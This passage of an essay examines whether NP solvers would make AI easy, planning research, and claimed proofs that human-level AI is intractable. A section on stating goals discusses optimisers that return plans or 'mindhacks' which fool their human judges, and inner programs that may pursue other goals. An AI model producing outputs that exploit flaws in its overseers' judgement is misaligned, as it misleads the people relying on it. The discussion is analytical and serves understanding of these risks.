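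To get a better estimate, the computer estimates the number of ways in which 100 independent runs could all end in disaster. That number is the 100th power of the original number, so even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of eight, its 100th root gives the original number to within about 2%. The same method works for Bayesian networks. The probability of a disease given some symptoms is the number of cases with both, divided by the number of cases with the symptoms, and the solver can estimate both numbers even if the symptoms are very rare.

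The results so far hold whether the NP solver is an algorithm or a black box that produces answers in some unknown way. The distinction matters when we want to find a policy whose risk of disaster is below one in a billion. With a black box, the computer can estimate the risk of any policy it already has. But it can't use the box to find a policy with a low estimate, because making the estimate also requires the box, and a 3-SAT formula can't contain a call to it. If the solver is an ordinary algorithm, we can write its steps into the formula, so the whole question becomes an NP question.

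The same is true of a robot that has to reach its charger from an unknown starting position without any observations, a problem called conformant planning. The computer has to decide whether some list of thirty actions works from every start. With a black box, it can find a start from which a given list fails, then find a new list that works from all the starts found so far, and repeat, but this may take exponentially many rounds. With an algorithm, it can turn "this list works from every start" into a polynomial-time check, then search for a list that passes.

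Questions with a fixed number of such alternations between "there is" and "for every" form the polynomial hierarchy. If P = NP, the argument about the robot can be repeated for each alternation, so every question in the hierarchy has a polynomial-time algorithm. But each added part can double the exponent. If the algorithm for NP questions takes n² steps, a question with two alternating parts takes about n⁴ steps and one with three takes about n⁸. For n = 1,000 and a billion steps a second, n⁴ steps take 17 minutes and n⁸ steps take 32 million years.

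In planning with partial observations, the number of alternations grows with the number of steps. Thirty steps would give an exponent of around a billion, so the argument doesn't give a polynomial-time algorithm for PSPACE, and nobody has found another argument that does. Seinosuke Toda proved that a fast method for exact counting would solve everything in the polynomial hierarchy, but nobody has proved the converse, so it is also unknown whether P = NP would make exact counting easy.

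These gaps matter less to the claim that an NP solver makes AI easy than they appear to in the table. The LessWrong commenter asked only for actions that produce the wanted outcome "with good probability" in a set number of steps. An NP solver finds such actions whenever a small policy can achieve this. The agent can also call the solver again after each observation, so it doesn't need a policy that covers every possible future. But it can't be sure of getting the best policy regardless of size, which may be much better than every small one.

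### Why many planning problems are easy

Planning programs routinely solve large problems, even though nobody has a fast method for solving every NP problem. Bylander argues that intractable theories can't explain intelligence, because no intelligent creature has time for intractable computations. He found that restrictions on operators had to be extremely severe to make every instance easy. Later planners instead exploit features that many practical problems have.

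Planners commonly start by solving an easier problem, in which actions never make a condition false. A robot that moves from the kitchen to the hall, for example, counts as being in both rooms. As in Bylander's easy case, planners can find a plan for this easier problem in polynomial time. The plan's length gives an estimate, called a heuristic, of the distance to the goal, and the planner explores the states that seem closest. Geffner points out that this method works for any problem in the language, without training.

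A planner can also ignore most states. In 2012, Nir Lipovetzky and Geffner proposed a search that explores states in order of distance from the start and keeps a state only if it makes some pair of facts true together for the first time. With twenty blocks there are about 3 × 10²⁰ arrangements, but only about 420 facts, such as "A is on B" or "C is clear". These facts form about 88,000 pairs, so the search keeps at most that many states. It still finds a shortest plan for putting any one block on any other, because some shortest plan produces a new pair of facts at each step.

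Lipovetzky and Geffner call the number of facts the search must track together the width of the problem. In most standard test domains, problems whose goal is a single fact have a width of at most two. Most real tasks have goals with many parts, so practical planners extend the method to reach the parts one after another. A version that tracks single facts played Atari video games about as well as DQN, a well-known learning program. It needed no training, but it took about half a second to choose each move.

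Intermediate goals shorten the search for a plan just as intermediate steps shorten the search for a model. If an agent with four actions knows four goals that divide a thirty-step plan into five parts of six steps each, it has to search only 5 × 4⁶, or 20,480, sequences instead of about 10¹⁸. This works only if the intermediate goals are right and reaching one doesn't prevent the agent from reaching the next. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a warehouse, a box in a corner can never move again, so a push that achieves one goal can make the puzzle unsolvable.

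Programs have learned heuristics from solved examples, and these can replace hand-made ones. But Malte Helmert and Gabriele Röger showed that the search can remain exponential even if the heuristic is never wrong by more than a small constant, as Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026) recall in *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space*.

A generalised plan avoids search by solving a whole family of problems with one rule, such as "unstack all the blocks, then build the new stacks from the bottom". Geffner describes a planner that had to move a marker onto a green block in an unknown position. It found a controller with only two internal states, which moves the marker along the table and up each stack in turn. The planner worked on a single arrangement, but the controller works for any number of blocks in any arrangement. The computation needed to find such a rule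 is done only once, and each new problem is then quick to solve.

Unless P = NP, no such rule can solve every instance of an NP-hard family quickly. Drexler and colleagues therefore let their rules include choices. An ordinary rule has to work whichever object it picks, so the agent never has to go back. A "choose" rule needs only one of its candidates to work, and the program tries them in turn. In Sokoban, for example, it can try pushing one box and, if that fails, go back and push another.

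Before using a set of rules, the program checks that they can't run forever. Drexler and colleagues prove that any set that passes produces only plans of polynomial length. The search can therefore follow one path at a time and discard the states it has left, so it needs only polynomial memory. The time can still be exponential in the number of real choices along a path. With ten candidates at each choice, three choices give at most 1,000 paths and thirty give at most 10³⁰. The bound on plan length rules out the Towers of Hanoi, where even the shortest plans can be exponentially long. It also means that the method can solve a whole family of problems only if deciding whether a plan exists is in NP, which rules out Sokoban unless NP = PSPACE.

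Drexler and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, to find the rules. One copy of the model proposed rules and another looked for tasks where those rules failed, while ordinary programs checked the results. Most sets of rules without choices took one proposal and cost between $1.07 and $2.46. The hardest domains, including Sokoban and the card game FreeCell, needed up to twenty proposals and up to $72.56. In most domains the training tasks had at most 65 objects, but some test tasks had thousands.

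The learned rules solved 1,709 of 1,890 test tasks. Levitron, the best of the three conventional planners in the comparison, solved 1,398. The lead comes entirely from domains in which the rules needed no choices:

| Method | Domains without choices (1,500 tasks) | Domains with choices (390 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rules | 1,486 | 223 |
| Levitron | 1,117 | 281 |
| LAMA | 1,034 | 234 |
| BFWS | 867 | 247 |

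The rules avoided choices in domains that theorists had already shown to be easy, such as deliveries and stacking blocks, but used choices in domains where planning is NP-complete or PSPACE-complete. Results in the harder domains varied a lot. In woodworking, the learned rules solved all 30 tasks, while the best conventional planner solved 16. In one set of 30 Sokoban tasks, the learned rules solved 3, while Levitron solved 27.

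## Attempts to prove that human-level AI is intractable

The hardness theorems on learning and planning concern methods that must handle every input of a given kind. Several researchers have tried to use such theorems to show that nobody can build human-level AI in practice. The most explicit attempt is *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024). They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so a program with human abilities can exist in principle. But they claim to have proved that nobody can find one by machine learning in a realistic amount of time, and they consider success within the next few decades astronomically unlikely.

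### The Ingenia theorem

The proof is about a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to train a program to behave like a person. Ingenia works under ideal conditions, with data free of errors and bias, and may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. If even Ingenia can't succeed, van Rooij and colleagues reason, neither can real engineers, who mostly train on text from the internet. They call the task AI-by-Learning and define it with these symbols:

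- D is the distribution of human behaviour. Each draw from D gives a situation s, written as n bits, and something that a person did in that situation, written as m bits.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation s.
- K is the length of the longest program that fits in Ingenia's computer memory.

The task is to find a program A of at most K bits such that, for situations drawn at random from D,

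Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance level. If there are 16 possible behaviours and people might show any of four, a random choice is right 25% of the time, and A has to be right slightly more often. The learning method only has to find such a program with probability δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be small, as long as they don't shrink faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. With n = 1,000 and d = 2, A would only have to be right 25.0001% of the time, and the method would only have to find such a program once in a million attempts.

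To show that no fast method can do this, van Rooij and colleagues use a problem they call Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver can draw pairs (x, y), in which x has n bits and y has one. It also receives a number k and a promise that one of two things is true:

1. Some fast program of at most k bits always computes y from x.
2. No program of at most k bits is right with probability above ½ + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

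With n = 1,000 and c = 0.1, the extra term is about 10⁻¹⁵¹, so in the second case no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin flip. Hirahara's theorem on short programs that label examples shows that it is NP-hard to distinguish this case from the one where a perfect program exists.

Suppose some fast method M solves AI-by-Learning. Then a computer can solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows. It treats each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, sets K equal to k, and runs M. It tests the resulting program on fresh pairs, repeats the whole process many times, and keeps the program with the best score. If that score is clearly above chance, the first case holds, and otherwise the second does.

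For example, suppose M succeeds once in 100 attempts, and a successful program is right 51% of the time. In the first case, a thousand attempts have an over 99.99% chance of producing at least one success, and that program gets about 510,000 of a million fresh pairs right. In the second case, each program gets about 500,000 right, give or take 500, and even the best of the thousand stays far below 510,000. The procedure is fast and almost never wrong. Under the usual assumption that NP problems are hard even for randomised algorithms, no fast procedure for Perfect-vs-Chance exists, so M can't exist either. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia theorem.

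They conclude that every AI system engineers can produce in the near future is a "decoy", which may look human but does not match human behaviour even approximately. They expect such systems to make errors in exponentially many situations, however much they improve. They extend this to single abilities such as language, reasoning and perception, which also have to work in an unlimited range of situations. They also think engineers could not build a mind from separately trained parts, because if making the parts and joining them were both feasible, building the whole would be feasible too, which would contradict the theorem.

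### Which distribution the proof covers

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this proof. D is initially the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof requires M to work on the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can come from any distribution that a fast program can sample. A method that learns human behaviour might fail on these pairs. If so, it can't be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there is no contradiction.

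The theorem therefore shows that for every fast learning method there is some distribution on which the method fails. The conclusion about AI requires that every fast method fail on the one distribution that people produce. Guerzhoy compares this inference to calling a particular logical formula hard because 3-SAT is NP-complete. The formula might have only two variables in each clause, and a fast algorithm solves all formulas of that kind.

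He also shows that the same reasoning would rule out things engineers have already done. The proof stays the same if we replace "human behaviour" with "the labels of photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection, yet neural networks learned to classify those photographs years ago. The proof would also rule out learning to tell whether an image is brighter or darker than average grey, which takes a few lines of code.

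A similar argument applies to human behaviour itself, such as typed replies in a conversation. A random string of characters is almost never something a person would type, so the chance level is close to zero. A program that answers every message with "Sorry, I don't know" gives a reply that a person might give in a good share of conversations. It therefore beats chance by a wide margin and solves AI-by-Learning as formally defined. Van Rooij and colleagues chose a weak requirement to make their theorem stronger, but a one-line program can meet it for the real distribution of human replies.

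They could set a higher standard, but then they would have to prove that human behaviour is hard to learn to that standard. Guerzhoy thinks that such a proof would first need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. It would also have to account for inductive biases, the built-in preferences that make a learning method good at some problems and bad at others. Convolutional networks, for example, learn images easily because their design suits the structure of images. Human behaviour has a lot of structure too. Recorded chess moves follow the rules of chess, and written sentences mostly follow grammar. Nobody has proved whether a bias suited to learning all of human behaviour exists.

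A more promising repair would use the fact that people can carry out algorithms. Someone with a secret key and enough time can compute a pseudorandom function on paper, and if one-way functions exist, no fast learner can predict the results from examples. But people without the key can't predict them either, so a machine that failed at this would be no less capable than they are. If the situation included the key, the machine would only have to follow a published method. Guerzhoy adds that people rarely do long computations in their heads, and that learning gets easier if the data include the steps they write down.

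### What is left of the theorem

Even for arbitrary distributions, the proof depends on the limit K. When one of Hirahara's hard cases has a short program, a learner that is allowed a longer one can easily find a parity rule that fits. Such a rule takes up about as many bits as a single input. Van Rooij and colleagues describe K as computer memory and concede that Ingenia can buy more. They also mention networks with tens of millions of parameters, which would have room for such a rule many times over.

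A version of the theorem without the length limit would need a cryptographic assumption, such as the existence of one-way functions. It would then restate Valiant's 1984 point that no fast learner can learn every easily computed function. Guerzhoy says the theorem shows no more than this when D is arbitrary. It would still not show that the result applies to human behaviour.

Van Rooij and colleagues have a stronger objection to the claim that human-level AI is inevitable. They argue that supporting this claim would require a feasible procedure and a proof that it will succeed. Guerzhoy agrees that no such proof exists. But this standard is very strict. Nobody proved in advance that neural networks would learn to classify photographs, and engineers usually find out whether a method works by trying it.

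The claim about decoys is empirical, so it needs evidence from tests. Van Rooij and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems looked human in easy tests and failed harder ones. But they write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. If that held for every possible test, no result could count against their claim, and without the theorem there is no reason to assume it does.

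A report by the Dutch language-studies site Neerlandistiek (2024) on a talk van Rooij gave before the paper came out words the theorem more carefully, saying that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This version is much closer to what the proof shows, but it leaves open whether reasonable assumptions about human cognition would make learning feasible.

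Patricia Rich, van Rooij and two colleagues had made a related argument in 2021 about a fictional cognitive scientist, Dr. Conjectura. Conjectura has data on how people behave and looks for an explanation of at most K bits that fits the data. Rich and colleagues proved that this task is intractable in general. *Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025), a philosophical essay, uses their theorems to argue against the view that the mind is a machine. But finding a short program that explains a machine's behaviour is just as hard in the worst case, so the theorems don't show that the mind isn't a machine.

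Van Rooij and Guest repeated the 2024 claim in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, published in a psychology journal in June 2026. They expect the Sun to die before machine learning produces human-level AI, and they now extend the argument to science, saying that nobody can automate cognitive science because producing theories is intractable. They do not discuss Guerzhoy's reply, which had been public since 2024 and was printed in 2026 by the journal that published the original paper. They also make an argument that does not depend on the theorem. According to Radboud University, they compare AI models to tide tables, which predicted the tides long before anyone could explain them. Similarly, a program that imitated people perfectly might still leave psychologists without an explanation of how people think.

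### The tractable cognition thesis

In 2008, van Rooij defended a much more widely useful idea, the tractable cognition thesis, which says that because brains are finite and have to act in time, whatever they compute must be tractable on the inputs they receive. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. If each fired 100 times a second and every firing tested one candidate answer, ten seconds of thought would cover about 9 × 10¹³ candidates, or all combinations of 46 yes-or-no choices, so a theory in which people blindly search all combinations of 100 such choices must be wrong.

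Cognitive scientists can use the thesis to test a theory before they have any data. In *Theory Before the Test*, van Rooij and Baggio (2021) argue for more theoretical work of this kind. A theory often states what problem the mind solves without saying how, and there may be many possible methods. There are dozens of ways to sort a list, for example. If the problem is intractable, every method is too slow on some inputs, so the theory needs changing whichever method the brain uses.

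One theory, for example, is that people work out the exact probability of every explanation for what they see. Exact inference in a Bayesian network is NP-hard in general, but it's fast if few causes have to be considered together. Psychologists could restrict the theory to these easy networks, then test its prediction that people do badly at problems in which many causes interact.

Defenders of such theories often reply that people only approximate the right answer. But approximating these probabilities is also NP-hard in general, as Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and van Rooij pointed out in a 2011 letter, *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure*. If a quick approximation works for people, the situations they meet must have some special feature, and defenders need to identify that feature rather than just say that people approximate. For example, people could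 estimate probabilities from imagined cases if what they have seen is fairly common, but not if it is very rare.

The thesis is a problem for anyone who uses complexity to argue that machines can't think. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 2000 that human thought requires solving the frame problem, which means working out what changes and what stays the same after an action. Guerzhoy (2026) points out in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that this problem is intractable in general, but that nobody claims people always solve it exactly. If people get by with partial solutions, machines may be able to as well. The same answer applies to any argument that machines can't do something people do because the task is NP-hard.

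This is also a problem for optimists, because people's success at finding decent routes, diagnoses and plans is not evidence that they have a general method that engineers could copy. They may rely on features of everyday situations that nobody has identified. Even if a fast program for human thought exists, finding it may take far longer than running it. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem allows for this, since it holds even if every program that Ingenia considers runs in polynomial time.

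### The argument from the existence of brains

Brains exist, so some physical process has produced human-level intelligence. Guerzhoy argues that anyone who thinks no physical process can feasibly produce beings with human-level language must therefore accept either that P = NP or that an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth, perhaps one we observe only because we would not exist without it. He finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe in such an event.

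NP-hardness describes how the difficulty of a whole family of problems grows, but evolution had to produce a working mind only once. A third possibility, then, is that the family is hard in the worst case but this one case was feasible with a lot of search. *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic*, a post on LessWrong, makes a similar point about proteins. Predicting how a chain of amino acids folds is NP-hard in standard models, yet the proteins in living cells fold quickly. Evolution kept the chains that happened to fold, so their speed doesn't show that folding is easy in general. Evolution also had billions of years and a planet full of organisms to search with, but someone building an AI needs only one mind that works, just as a cell needs only proteins that fold.

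The existence of brains proves more about some tasks than others. It proves that running a human-level mind is feasible, since a brain does so in real time.

Learning to behave like a person is feasible too, because children do it within about twenty years. If a child's brain is a computer, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, then a computer can quickly learn the real distribution of human behaviour. This is the strongest reason to think that their theorem can't be extended to that distribution. Unlike Dr. Ingenia, who only collects examples, children can also ask questions, try things out and get corrected. But van Rooij and colleagues say that their result holds for any method of producing the AI, and an engineer could let a machine learn in these ways too.

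Children also start with a brain that evolution designed, so their success is little evidence of how hard it is to find such a design. A computer that tested a billion designs a second would need about 3 × 10²⁷ years to test one for each creature in Baum's larger estimate. Engineers don't have to repeat that search. They can study brains and train systems on records of what people have written and done, which evolution didn't have. The number of creatures therefore measures the size of one successful search, and a better search might need far fewer trials.

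### Whether complexity limits how far AI can exceed people

A weaker claim is that human-level AI is possible but can't far surpass people, because both face the same hard problems. The writer Ramez Naam used this argument against a sudden explosion of machine intelligence. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. He seems to have reasoned that the AI could do twice the team's work, which would produce a mind √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, and therefore about 70% as intelligent as the AI. The technologist Nathan Myhrvold similarly expected that people who work on computationally hard problems would always have work.

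In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern reconstructs the argument behind such claims, according to which most tasks that matter are NP-hard or worse, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals. It therefore earns only slightly greater rewards, which make little difference in the long run. Gwern thinks every step of this argument is doubtful or false.

The first fails because NP-hardness concerns exact answers in the worst case. Programs have found the shortest tour of 85,900 cities and, for a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, a route at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest. An agent can also change the task. For example, a warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way can follow markers placed on the floor.

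Complexity theory also ignores constant factors and the amount of hardware, so it allows two agents to differ enormously in speed on the same hard problem. Naam's argument assumes a fixed amount of computing. Under his square law, each doubling of intelligence quadruples the computing required, so ten doublings would take about a million times as much. Gwern considers increases of that size possible. He also notes that an AI would never have to accept a successor 70% as intelligent as itself, because it could copy itself.

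Small advantages can also have large effects. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak, when his chess rating was about 2882, to a 2016 program rated 3358. The program would win about 94% of games and about 99.8% of five-game matches. Machines already beat everyone at chess and Go, which are also hard in the sense Myhrvold had in mind. Humans have 113 times as many neurons as a cat and have changed the whole planet, even though extra neurons seem to bring diminishing returns among animals. For example, a cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse, but it isn't eleven times better at catching mice.

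This is a convincing reply to Naam and Myhrvold, but some of Gwern's examples also support a more modest limit. If a known route is within 0.0474% of the shortest, no intelligence can improve it by more than that. A small edge in each move is enough in chess, where the aim is to beat an opponent, but a doctor treating a disease gains much less from being slightly better than the next doctor. Gwern concludes that complexity classes offer little guidance, and that establishing a real limit would require a detailed analysis of how computing power leads to results in the world. Predictions that AI will far outperform people need the same kind of analysis.

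Naam's own example, computational chemistry, shows what such an analysis might look like. He writes that computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since the 1950s, but the field is still hard. If each extra particle doubled the computing needed for an exact simulation, a trillion times more computing would allow only 40 more particles. If the computing needed grew with the square of the number of particles, as it does for the fastest and least accurate methods, the same increase would allow a million times as many. An AI's advantage over human chemists would then depend mostly on whether it found approximations that are both fast and accurate.

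No such approximation is known for breaking good encryption. If an attacker trying every key gets a trillion times more computing power, the defender can cancel the advantage by adding 40 bits to the key. If one-way functions exist, this limit applies to every AI. But Gwern points out that the US National Security Agency has mostly got round encryption rather than broken it, for example by intercepting computers in the mail, stealing keys and exploiting software bugs.

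## Are learning and planning enough, and are both needed?

A machine that used a fast NP solver to find models and plans would still need a goal, a way to choose its experiments and a language for its models. It would also have to deal with being part of the world it models. The solver could help with some of these problems.

### Stating the goal

In *What would you do with a solution to 3-SAT?*, one critic objected that the solver would help only with "precisely defined questions", and that nobody has defined intelligence precisely. The commenter who made the original claim replied that the solver needs some property of the outcome that a computer can check, not a definition of intelligence. The critic took this to mean that programmers would have to specify the right output for every input. They misunderstood each other because the critic imagined asking the solver to design an AI, while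 the commenter wanted to make it a component of the AI. Chess programs show that the reply is sound, though limited, because their programmers write a test for checkmate and the program searches for good moves.

But many goals have no such test. Nobody can write a program that checks whether a plan will stop climate change without making people worse off. One substitute is to let people judge. In his blog post *The NP genie*, Aaronson imagines a genie that answers a question, in at most 1,000 characters, only by pointing to ordinary evidence that would convince every competent person who examines it. It could reveal where the missing Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 is, because a search team could go and look. The genie can't answer some questions. It might lead archaeologists to an old chest, but one commenter asked how they could tell that it was the Ark of the Covenant. Another pointed out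 that no evidence could show in advance which lottery numbers will win.

Noah Stephens-Davidowitz raised a more serious problem in the comments. If people ask the genie for a plan to stop climate change, it will find one they expect to work, which may not work. Suppose one plan in a million works, and people approve all of these but also mistakenly approve one failing plan in a thousand. Then they approve about 1,000 failing plans for every plan that works, and if the genie returns any approved plan, that plan will almost certainly fail. Human planners avoid this partly because they don't search through every plan that could fool them.

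As a partial remedy, Stephens-Davidowitz also suggested asking the genie for an argument that would convince people that the plan is bad. If the genie finds such arguments against 999 of the 1,000 failing plans and none of the working ones, the chance that a remaining plan works rises to one in two. But people can also fall for bad arguments against good plans, and he still suspected that a genie working against its users would be far more likely to produce a dystopia than a utopia. Aaronson noted that mathematics is safer because a computer can check a proof once someone has expanded the sketch in full.

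A similar worry came up on LessWrong, where one participant had proposed using an NP solver to find phrases that a simulated person would classify as insights. Another feared that many of them would be "mindhacks", which exploit flaws in the reader's mind instead of telling the reader anything true. The first participant suggested keeping the phrases short, taking the top 100,000 in random order instead of only the best one, using ten simulated people and having a team discuss the results. The participant thought these precautions would make the method no riskier than ordinary thinking, since people can also talk themselves into nonsense. Taking a large random selection reduces the danger, because the phrase with the highest score is the one most likely to exploit a flaw in the judge, but some danger remains.

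### Choosing what to observe

Model induction takes the data as given. A machine that has only ever seen a factory by day can find the smallest program that fits its record, but this doesn't tell it to go and look at the night shift. It can find out where its knowledge runs out by asking the solver another question:

Are there two programs of at most N bits that both fit the data but predict different results for some experiment of at most T actions?

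The certificate consists of the two programs and the experiment. If the answer is "no", the machine has nothing more to learn from experiments and programs of that length.

A machine with an NP solver can choose informative experiments. It first draws 1,000 programs almost at random from all those that fit the data. It then looks for an experiment with two possible results, each predicted by at least 400 of the 1,000 programs. Whichever result occurs, at least about 40% of all the fitting programs are ruled out. Starting from 2¹⁰⁰ programs, about 136 such experiments are enough to leave only one. The LessWrong commenter seems to have been right that a small addition is enough, because choosing an experiment is a planning problem whose goal is to find one where the remaining programs predict different results.

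Such experiments don't always exist. If a door opens with one of a million codes, each failed attempt rules out only one code. No solver can shorten this search, because the machine's observations contain no information about which remaining code is right.

The machine also has to decide how much reward to give up to learn. AIXI experiments whenever it expects to gain more reward from what it learns than it gives up. But Jan Leike and Hutter argue in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that this leads to too little exploration, and they cite Laurent Orseau's proof that AIXI doesn't come to act optimally in every computable environment. An agent that wrongly expects an experiment not to be worthwhile won't carry it out, so it never discovers its mistake.

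### The language in which models are short

Which hypothesis is shortest depends on the language used to describe it, as in Goodman's riddle about emeralds. The choice of language matters little for prediction, but Leike and Hutter showed that it can matter a great deal for an agent that acts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains one of their examples, the "dogmatic prior", which makes the agent nearly certain that it will never get reward again if it departs from some arbitrary policy.

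For example, suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.1 per step by sitting still and could get up to 1 per step by moving. Its language adds five bits to every ordinary program, which divides each one's weight by 32. The remaining weight, about 97%, goes to a program that gives 0.1 per step for sitting still and ends all rewards as soon as the agent moves. The expected reward for moving is then at most 1/32, or about 0.03 per step, so the agent sits still. While it does, the ordinary programs may predict the same rewards as the punishing one, in which case the agent's observations don't change their relative weights. If the agent only had to predict, the five bits would add at most 1.7 to Solomonoff's bound on the sum of squared errors.

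The language also affects the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if the measure uses a different language from AIXI's, and that any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum in a suitable language. They conclude that this undermines all existing optimality results for AIXI. In his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike calls the languages behind such examples unnatural, but he has no definition of a natural one. One could allow only languages that a short program can translate into a reference language, but someone would still have to choose the reference language.

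These examples are artificial because someone has to build the punishment into the language. In an ordinary programming language, a program that ends all rewards when the agent moves is longer than the same program without that rule. So an engineer is unlikely to choose a dogmatic language by accident, although no theorem guarantees that a familiar language is a good one.

Bennett (2024) makes a more radical objection in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* He argues that a rule's success in new cases depends on what it permits, while its simplicity depends on how it is written. If a language had a separate word for every set of possible situations, every rule would be one word long, and simplicity could not favour any of them. He prefers the "weakest" rule that fits the known cases, meaning the one that excludes the least. Suppose a dog has always got food when it sat on command, and happened to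 face north each time. "Sit" and "sit facing north" both fit, but "sit" permits more and will work in more places. It would still be the better rule in a language that had a word for sitting while facing north but none for sitting, even though it would take longer to express.

Bennett proves that preferring weak rules is the best way to learn from few examples if all tasks are equally likely. In his earlier experiments, weak rules generalised 110% to 500% better than simple ones. He thinks preferring simple rules works in practice because people design languages, and natural selection shapes organisms, so that versatile rules have short forms.

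The argument explains why short programs in a well-chosen language predict well, but it depends on an assumption about how common different tasks are. If some are much more common than others, the weakest rule may not be the best. Either way, somebody has to decide in advance what kind of rule the solver should look for.

### An agent inside the world it models

AIXI is separate from its environment, but a real machine is part of the world it models. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss the resulting problems in *Embedded Agency* (2019). One is that the agent's model has to fit inside the agent, although the world is much larger. Searching for compact models partly addresses this. Another is that the agent's model of the world has to cover the agent itself. If the machine predicts its own next decision by simulating itself, it has to leave something out, because a complete simulation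 would have to include the simulation it is running, and so on without end.

Planning becomes harder to define as well. An agent plans by comparing what would happen if it took action A with what would happen if it took action B. Suppose the agent knows its own program and can prove that it will take A. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a false statement, so the agent can prove both "if I take B, I will be rich" and "if I take B, I will be ruined". Demski and Garrabrant list how to reason about such cases as an open problem. They also ask how an agent can keep its parts from working against it. For example, if the NP solver returns a program that itself makes plans, the machine has to make sure that this program pursues the machine's goals.

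In *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, Bennett (2022) compares AIXI to Descartes's view that mind and body are separate. He suggests replacing the model of the environment with a model of a task, which describes only how to reach a particular goal with a particular body in a particular place. Such a model can be much smaller, but it may leave out facts that matter for other goals.

The LessWrong commenter thought that even a machine that never modified itself could cause trouble despite such difficulties. That seems right for most tasks. People plan journeys without a complete model of their own brains, and a chess program treats its own move as a free choice. The difficulties matter more when others can predict the agent or own copies of it. For instance, if several traders have NP solvers, each trader's model of the market has to include what the other solvers will find. If the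 solver is a black box, the machine can't write this model as a 3-SAT formula.

### Prediction and understanding

Even if a solver found the smallest circuit that reproduces share prices, people might not understand it. A smallest circuit has no repetition that would help reveal its structure, because any repetition would allow a smaller circuit. Well-compressed files look like random noise for the same reason.

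The machine doesn't need to understand the circuit, because it can plan with any circuit that correctly predicts the effects of the machine's actions. People who want to understand the circuit can ask the solver whether some input makes the predicted price fall by more than 10%, or whether some 100-bit program agrees with the circuit on 90% of a sample of inputs. Such a program would be a rough summary of the circuit, and if none exists, any summary that accurate must be longer than 100 bits.

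The solver could also improve the machine itself. The question would be:

Is there a program of at most N bits that completes at least 95% of these 1,000 tasks within K steps, if it may call the solver?

This is an NP question if the solver is an ordinary algorithm rather than a black box. The machine could then start with a clumsy method of learning and planning and search for one that makes better use of the solver. This is a good reply to many claims that some ability is missing, because anyone who can write a test for the ability can add that test to the tasks. If the tasks are a random sample and N is small enough, the Occam bound also gives reason to expect success on new tasks of the same kind.

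But no algorithm can answer every question about what programs do. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever stop, and Henry Rice later extended this to every property of a program's output that some programs have and others lack. An NP solver doesn't change that, so some programs will never do anything forbidden but the solver won't be able to prove it. The question becomes answerable when time and input are limited. For example, whether any input of up to 1,000 bits leads to a forbidden output within a million steps is an NP question, because running the program on such an input confirms that it does. The machine can therefore get guarantees for a limited period, if someone has specified what is forbidden.

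### Whether general agents need a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its world, whatever method trained it. This challenges the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligence doesn't require an internal model, because the world is its own best model. For example, a robot that can see the obstacle in front of it doesn't need a map to avoid it. Richens, Abel and colleagues write that the success of model-free programs across many tasks has largely supported Brooks's view.

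The theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of states and that the agent always sees the current one. Each action leads to each next state with a fixed probability, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it has at least two actions. Its policy takes a goal as input and involves no randomness. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as "get to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. For each goal, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. Someone who sees only which actions the agent picks for different goals can then work out the probability P of each transition with an error of at most

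√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is ½ and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for n = 101 and 0.024 for n = 1,001. Even if the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal agent would, the error is at most 0.07 for n = 1,001.

A stiff door that opens on 30% of pushes illustrates the proof. The agent must press one of two buttons and then push the door 100 times. If it presses red, it has to get the door open at most r times, and if it presses blue, more than r times. An optimal agent presses blue for r = 29 and red for r = 30, because the door will probably open more than 29 times but not more than 30. The point where it switches gives an estimate of about 0.3 for the probability that the door opens. An agent with δ = 0.1 must switch at the same point. If δ is 0.9, the agent may press either button for any r from 24 to 35, so its choices give a rougher estimate.

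The range of goals is essential. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the probabilities can be recovered from an agent that only has to reach its goals in one step, because it only needs to know which action is best. Agents that pursue one fixed reward also need to know little. *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?*, a LessWrong post, puts this information at log₂(number of actions) bits per state, under standard ways of adding up rewards. With 20 states and five actions, the total is about 46 bits, while the world has 1,900 independent probabilities.

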